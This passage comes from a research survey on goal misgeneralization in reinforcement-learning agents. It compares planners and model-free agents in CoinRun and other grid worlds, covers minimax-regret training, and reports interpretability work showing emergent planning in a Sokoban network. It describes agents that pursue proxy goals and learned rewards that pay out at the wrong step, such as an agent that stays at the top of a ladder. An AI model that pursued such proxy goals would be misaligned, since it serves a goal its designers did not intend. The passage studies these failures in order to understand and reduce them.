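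Blüml and colleagues write that Dreamer may extrapolate better, but they did not test it or any other planner. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) argues that a causal model would avoid the Pong shortcut. Such a model would represent the ball as the cause of the paddle's movement, so it would still predict the ball correctly when the paddle stopped. The paper introduces a tool for extracting causal models from games, but it does not show that a MuZero- or Dreamer-style agent would learn one from ordinary play.

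### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have trained a MuZero-, PlaNet- or Dreamer-style agent on rewards that fit both a proxy goal and the intended goal, then tested it where the two goals differ. So planners and model-free agents have not been directly compared on goal misgeneralization.

Some studies come close to such a test. Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on CoinRun, but only with the coin in its usual place. *Tape* (2026) tested a DreamerV3-style agent after changing the rules of its environment. The agent succeeded in about 3.6% of attempts, compared with 18.7% for a planner that knew the true rules, and its prediction error grew about fourfold over 16 simulated steps. Because *Tape* changed the rules and not a proxy, the result concerns the agent's competence rather than its goal.

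The missing experiment could use existing environments. Someone could train MuZero and the matched Q-learning agent from Anand and colleagues' study on standard CoinRun levels, move the coin, and record whether each agent went to the coin, went to the end of the level, or reached neither. Varying the share of training levels with a moved coin would show whether a planner needs fewer of them to learn to go to the coin.

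### What a planner would probably do

Everything in this part is inference from how the agents work and from experiments on other systems. No one has tested these predictions on planners.

If the reward data are ambiguous, a planner should be about as likely to misgeneralize as a model-free agent, because its reward model has to choose between the same features. The planner in the corridor example did exactly this. Shah and colleagues give another example, in which an assistant learns a user's taste in flights from past choices and then picks the flight with the highest learned reward. The user, Alice, dislikes stops, night flights and high prices. Her true weights for price, stops and night flying are (−1, −5, −3). In the two choices that the assistant sees, Alice takes a non-stop flight at night over flights with a stop:

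| Choice | Price | Stops | Night | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1, taken** | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| 1, rejected | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| 1, rejected | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| **2, taken** | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |
| 2, rejected | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| 2, rejected | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |

The learned weights, (1, −5, 2), fit both choices perfectly. They also make the assistant prefer expensive night flights, so in the test it books the worst flight available, even though it has an explicit objective and searches its options without error. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) raises the same problem for learned rewards in general, which can depend on features that correlate with reward but don't cause it.

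A planner's training determines whether its model represents the coin. MuZero's hidden state has to support predictions of reward, value and policy, and in ordinary CoinRun the end wall predicts the reward as accurately as the coin does, so the hidden state could omit the coin. Trinh and colleagues' PPO agent seems to have discarded the coin for a similar reason. PlaNet and Dreamer learn to reconstruct the screen image, so their latent states are more likely to keep the coin, though a small object contributes little to the reconstruction error. A few new examples might correct the reward model if the hidden state includes the coin, but otherwise no reward model that takes only the hidden state as input can detect it.

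The three designs would then behave differently. PlaNet would probably fail to learn CoinRun, since the only reward lies far beyond its 12 simulated actions, so it could not be used to test which goal an agent learns. Dreamer acts without search, so it should resemble the PPO agent and could have the same mismatch between actor and critic. Its simulated experience adds a further risk, because its model was trained only on levels with the coin beside the end wall and may generate a coin there whatever the real level contains.

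MuZero could follow either its policy or its value function. Suppose it had the PPO agent's mismatch, with a policy that gives moving right a probability of 0.95 at the permeable wall and a value function that rates staying there clearly higher. As long as the search has found no difference in value between the two actions, MuZero's selection formula makes it try staying after about 18 simulations. The search would then find the higher value and spend most of its remaining simulations on staying, so the agent would stop at the wall. If the policy instead gave moving right a probability of 0.99, as in the earlier example, the search would never try staying, and the agent would go through the wall. In both cases the agent would behave coherently but miss the coin.

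Planners should have an advantage when the rewards are clear and only the usefulness of something is ambiguous. In Monster Gridworld, a reward model would learn that apples give reward and shields do not. Once the monsters were gone, a planner could find an apple with a short search and choose it over a shield. The same applies to keys and chests. Hubinger and colleagues make this argument about the lamp and the button, reasoning that a model trained to predict when reward arrives should not predict it for the steps that lead up to it. A learned value function does assign value to those steps, so a planner that relied on one would have less of an advantage.

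However, reward models sometimes give reward at the wrong time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which agents played Atari games with reward functions learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward function also gave reward at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. A planner's reward model usually trains on the actual reward at each step, which should make this error less common.

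A planner with a bad reward model might not appear to have any goal. In *Value Internalization* (2024), an agent trained on an internal reward model that had seen only a twelfth of the usual data. The agent optimized this reward correctly, but because the reward was inconsistent, it moved in loops without reaching its target. An observer would probably call this a capability failure. Errors in the transition model can have a similar effect. According to *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018), a flawed model simulates situations that never occur in the real environment, and ordinary reward data do not determine what those situations are worth. Planning can then fail badly even if the reward function is perfect for real situations.

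### Choosing training levels by regret

If ambiguous training data cause goal misgeneralization, designers could add levels where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior, but they may not know what the proxy is. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an automatic adversary to find such levels. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the policy's own return. Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mixture of levels, while minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across levels.

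Suppose the cheese is in the corner of the maze in 99% of levels. Ignoring discounting, a mouse that always goes to the corner has an average return of 0.99, and a mouse that looks for the cheese has an average return of 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could produce either mouse. But an adversary that chooses levels in response to the corner-seeking policy would put the cheese elsewhere every time, which would give that policy a regret of 1.

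Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this. Let α be the share of training levels in which following the proxy costs return, and ε the amount by which training may fall short of the best average. With returns scaled between 0 and 1, a policy that follows the proxy loses at most α on average. If α is no larger than ε, training can therefore accept it, however badly it does in the test. For minimax regret, the argument has three steps:

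1. The policy can see the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level and has a worst-case regret of 0.
2. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels.
3. The test levels are one such mixture, so the policy comes within ε of the best possible return there.

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can generate, and it assumes that the reward is correct in all of them. The conclusion is weaker if the agent can't see the whole level.

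The experiments used PPO agents in three grid worlds, with cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. Under ordinary training, the proxy and intended goals had to differ in about 10% of levels for agents to learn the intended goal in the first and third worlds, and in about 1% in the second. This suggests that the 2% that was enough in CoinRun does not apply generally.

The regret-based methods keep a store of levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and train on those more often. One method only reuses levels it has already sampled, while ACCEL also makes small edits to them. With cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly when 1% of the original levels distinguished the proxy goal from the intended one. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best return for each level, it generalized correctly in all three worlds at every nonzero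 share of such levels they tried, down to 1 in 100,000.

That information is usually unavailable, so the practical version estimates the best possible return in a level from the highest return the agent has achieved there. In the keys-and-chests world, an agent was unlikely to do well by chance in the levels that mattered, so its best result was poor and its estimated regret was small. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. When no training level separated the goals, none of the methods could help much unless ACCEL's edits could create such a level.

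The agents were model-free, and the paper mentions world models only as a possible source of training levels. The theorems apply to policies of any design, so they would also cover a planner if its training came close enough to minimax regret.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goal from its training history. They trained PPO agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes, and then trained some of them on a second target. Afterwards they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 different pairs, which included colours and shapes the agent had never seen.

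Agents preferred objects that shared features with their targets, and shape generally mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues' agent had relied on colour, so neither feature matters more in every setting. Agents kept their goals from the first stage through the second. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

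Brown and Young reproduce much of this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the target's value to a fixed level and divides the increase among its features in proportion to the square of how easily the network learns each one. Suppose shapes are twice as easy to learn as colours and the fixed level is 5. An agent that trains on a red cross then values crosses at 4 and red at 1, the same four-to-one split as in the corridor when the wall's signal was twice the coin's. If it next trains on a red diamond, red already supplies 1 of the 5, and the remaining 4 is split in the same ratio, which raises diamonds to 3.2 and red to 1.8. The agent still values crosses at 4, so when it reaches either a black cross or a black diamond, it should choose the cross about 69% of the time, even though it trained on diamonds more recently.

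When fitted to agents with one stage of training, this model also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. It could help a designer choose a training order that makes an agent less likely to learn a proxy. However, a version that ignored training order did almost as well, so the model may not fully capture order effects.

Brown and Young's other finding bears directly on the theory about planners, which predicts that one simple goal should explain a planner's behaviour across situations, but not the behaviour of an agent that has only a collection of habits. They gave each object a single score for each agent, fitted the scores to three quarters of the object pairs, and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. These agents had no built-in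 search, and nothing in their training required consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects.

The study used one training method, one kind of maze and one training run per agent, and it tested only whether agents chose consistently between two visible objects. A planner might still be more consistent over longer tasks or in less familiar environments. But model-free agents can pass at least a simple version of the test, so a planner would have to score well above 90% in the same mazes to show that search makes much difference there.

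## Model-free agents that learn to plan

Brown and Young's agents had no built-in search, but they may have learned to look ahead anyway, because "model-free" describes only an agent's design. Researchers have studied this possibility most closely in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

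### A Sokoban agent with no planning parts

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built the agent from standard neural network parts and trained it with an actor-critic method. Its network, DRC, has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Each of its three layers updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the squares around it. The network runs all three layers three times before each move and carries its memory over to the next move. No part of the network is designed to predict the next state or compare possible moves.

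Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They reasoned that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better when it has more time to compute. They trained the agent on 900,000 four-box levels and tested it on unseen levels. The table compares the agent with a large ResNet (a standard image-processing network without memory) and with three networks with some built-in structure for planning.

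| Network | Unseen levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| I2A, which simulates ahead with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC, which has the structure of a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | 12% | 56% |

(I2A's developers had reported about 90% under somewhat different training conditions.)

DRC also generalized to levels with more boxes than it had seen in training. With seven boxes, its success rate fell by only 3.5%, compared with 34% for I2A in earlier work. When Guez and colleagues cut the training set to 10,000 levels, DRC solved 6.5% fewer new levels than training levels. The gap was 33.5% for a smaller version with one layer that ran once per move.

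Making the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level gave it more computing time but no new information, since the board did not change. With this extra time, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A network whose memory was not laid out like the board did not improve.

These results suggest planning, but a large collection of good habits might produce the same behaviour. Settling the question required looking inside the network.

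### Reading and changing the plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* counts an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. This definition doesn't require a separate world model. The researchers trained their own DRC agent and looked for plans using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's activations.

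For every square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could be "never". The probes were much more accurate when they used the network's memory than when they used the board itself. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

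The researchers could also watch the routes develop. The arrows grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often for several boxes at once. In some levels, the network first drew a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one because something blocked the way. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the arrows became better predictions of its later actions.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers tested whether the agent uses its plans by changing them. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, 200 for the agent's path and 200 for the path of a box. They then altered the network's memory so that it represented "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of the walking levels, depending on which layer they altered, and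 pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of the box levels. Changes of the same size based on untrained probes succeeded 4% to 34% of the time.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on standard difficult levels. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. Altering the planned direction of a push changed the agent's action accordingly about 49% of the time. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success with any of them, because the intervention tended to fail when the new push would get a box stuck.

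In most cases, the agent formed a better plan and followed it once the researchers stopped interfering. Its return to the same goal after a disturbance suggests coherent goal pursuit, but this is only limited evidence, because the researchers changed the agent's memory for one square at a time and the other squares still held parts of the old plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found out what the extra computing time was for. In levels that the agent solved only after standing still for six steps, it had otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The agent had even learned to gain time for itself. At the start of a level it sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, although every step cost it reward. Three results suggest that most of these loops served to buy time:

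- Making the agent stand still for six steps first removed about 75% of the early loops.
- When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of idle steps, the agent's next 30 or more moves were the same in at least 60% of levels.
- When they retrained the agent with an idle action that cost less than moving, it used that action in place of many of the loops.

Someone who saw only the behaviour might have taken the loops for a capability failure.

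### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the planning process in the network's weights. The memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number per square. In 59 of them, the numbers represent the planned movements of the boxes or the agent. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right from that square. A plan develops as follows:

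1. The network marks a few squares next to each box and each target as possible ends of a path.
2. Its weights extend each path one square at a time. They favour straight lines, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. Another path can then take its place.
4. If two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

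The weights that extend the paths contain part of a transition model, because they encode that a box pushed to the right ends up one square to the right. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 plan channels at a single step lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The researchers found the same kinds of structure in four more networks they trained separately. The competition between directions appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

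This planner has a weakness under distribution shift. The original network accepts only boards of the training size, so the researchers used a simpler output stage that works on any board. The network could then solve zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 squares but failed on anything larger, because the numbers along a path faded before its two ends met. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 × 25. The network fails because it can't maintain a long plan, which is a capability failure rather than a wrong goal or a false belief about how boxes move.

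### Does it search, and for what?

The 2024 study distinguishes a plan from a search, which generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and picks the best. It found no representation of how good each plan was and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense. The 2025 study found competing path segments whose strength works like a score, and called the network a mesa-optimizer.

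The newer evidence favours some form of search. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer also requires an explicitly represented objective, and in this network the score is part of the plan itself. The network has no separate reward model that an engineer could replace to change the search's target.

The network's criterion for choosing plans also differs slightly from its training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so shorter paths earn more, but path strength doesn't represent length. The network normally favours short paths only because their two ends meet sooner.

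To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished paths into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer path when each had two squares left to fill, and the shorter path when the longer one had three squares left and the shorter one two. The network therefore uses "the path that connects first" as a proxy for "the shortest path", and the two differ only under unusual conditions. This is a mild example, because the test used one specially designed level and the researchers had to edit the memory to make them differ.

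It is also the closest thing to a changed-goal test on this agent. No published experiment appears to have trained the agent with a proxy that coincided with the targets and then separated the two, or to have given it a new kind of goal. The interventions on its plans changed its route but not its destination. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes understanding and modifying such an agent's goals as part of a longer-term research agenda.

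Such an experiment would be easier to interpret here than in CoinRun. Suppose every target lay against the left wall in training but elsewhere in the test. The probes could show whether the network's paths grew backward from the targets or from the wall, even if the agent got a box stuck and finished nothing. An experimenter could then tell a wrong goal from a capability failure without relying on the agent's final position.

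### What a general agent must have learned

The Sokoban network learned a fragment of a transition model because it helped with one game. *General agents contain world models* proves that agents able to pursue many goals must learn much more. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules do not change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
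- The agent observes the state fully, takes a goal as input and does not choose its actions at random.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach room B, then take the right-hand door", or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. Someone who can only give the agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

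√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9) on goals with 1,001 subgoals has nearly the same limit, 0.071.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a jammed door in the maze opens 30% of the time when the robot pushes it, then closes again. The experimenter asks the robot to press a red or a blue button and then push the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most r times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than r times. The robot can't change the door's chance of opening, so its only decision is which button to press.

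For r = 2, red succeeds 38% of the time and blue 62%, so a good robot presses blue. For r = 3, red succeeds 65% of the time, so the robot switches to red. An observer who sees the switch at 3 can infer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 1,000 pushes, the range is only about 0.001 wide. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole transition model.

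The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results. The same paper proves that an agent can be perfect at every goal it must reach on its next step without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. Agents may also ignore rare events, since a small absolute error can be large compared with a tiny probability.

The competence assumption is demanding, but the method can work without it. The researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length tested, each agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the proof to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half, though the recovered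 model is less accurate.

A huge table that lists the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without any search, because whoever filled it in had to use the same information.

The theorem also can't be used to infer an agent's goal, because its proof derives a model from the agent's policy and a goal the observer already knows. By contrast, planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a model and a policy. The theorem assumes that the agent does well at the goals it receives, which rules out goal misgeneralization on those goals.

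### What the labels hide

If some of the model-free agents in an experiment have learned to plan, the difference between them and the model-based agents will understate the effect of planning. In the simplest case, where the groups differ only in how many of their agents plan,

measured difference = (share of planners in the model-based group − share in the model-free group) × effect of planning

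Suppose that a change of conditions lowers the scores of agents that plan by 10 points and those of other agents by 30, so planning reduces the loss by 20 points. If every model-based agent plans and no model-free agent does, a comparison of the two groups shows the full 20-point difference. If half of the model-free agents plan, the difference falls to 10. If a fifth of the model-based agents also act without searching, as Dreamer does, it falls to 6.

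Model-based and model-free agents also differ in ways other than planning, so comparing the two groups can even make planning look harmful when it helps. For example, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* cites evidence that DRC agents, which are labeled model-free, outperform MuZero, which is labeled model-based, at Sokoban. The better explanation is that both agents plan, and DRC learned a method that suits the game. Going by the labels alone, planning would seem to be a disadvantage in a game that depends on it.

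When Hamrick and colleagues switched off MuZero's search at test time, the agent kept about 90% of its score. However, its policy network may have learned to look ahead internally. Other researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside a chess-playing network. The experiment therefore measures the value of the hand-written search, which may be less than the value of planning.

How much this matters for a given experiment depends on its agents. The tabular Q-learning agent in the LoCA grid has only a table of values, so it can't have learned to plan, and that comparison is sound. Planning is harder to rule out in deep networks. Researchers have found evidence of it in DRC agents playing Sokoban and a simplified Pacman, and in a ResNet playing Sokoban. It is not yet known whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments. In CoinRun, a move rarely has bad consequences many steps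 later, so the agents there probably had little to gain from learning to plan.

MuZero may have generalized no better than the matched Q-learning agent to new Procgen levels partly because the Q-learning agent had also learned to plan. The explanation that MuZero's world model was poor is better supported, because improving the model raised MuZero's scores.

Experimenters could test each agent for planning instead of relying on the labels "model-free" and "model-based". They could give the agent extra computing time, probe its internal representations for a plan, and change the plan to see whether its behavior changes. But a negative result would be hard to interpret. A ResNet has no memory, so extra time on the same board wouldn't change its output even if it plans, and a probe can miss a plan if researchers train it to detect the wrong concepts.

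A cleaner experiment would use a single network. It would wipe 37 of the Sokoban agent's 59 plan channels, or its 37 other channels as a control, and measure how much each change hurts performance on familiar and altered levels. Both versions would share the same training and design, so a larger loss from wiping plan channels on the altered levels would be much better evidence that planning helps an agent cope with change.
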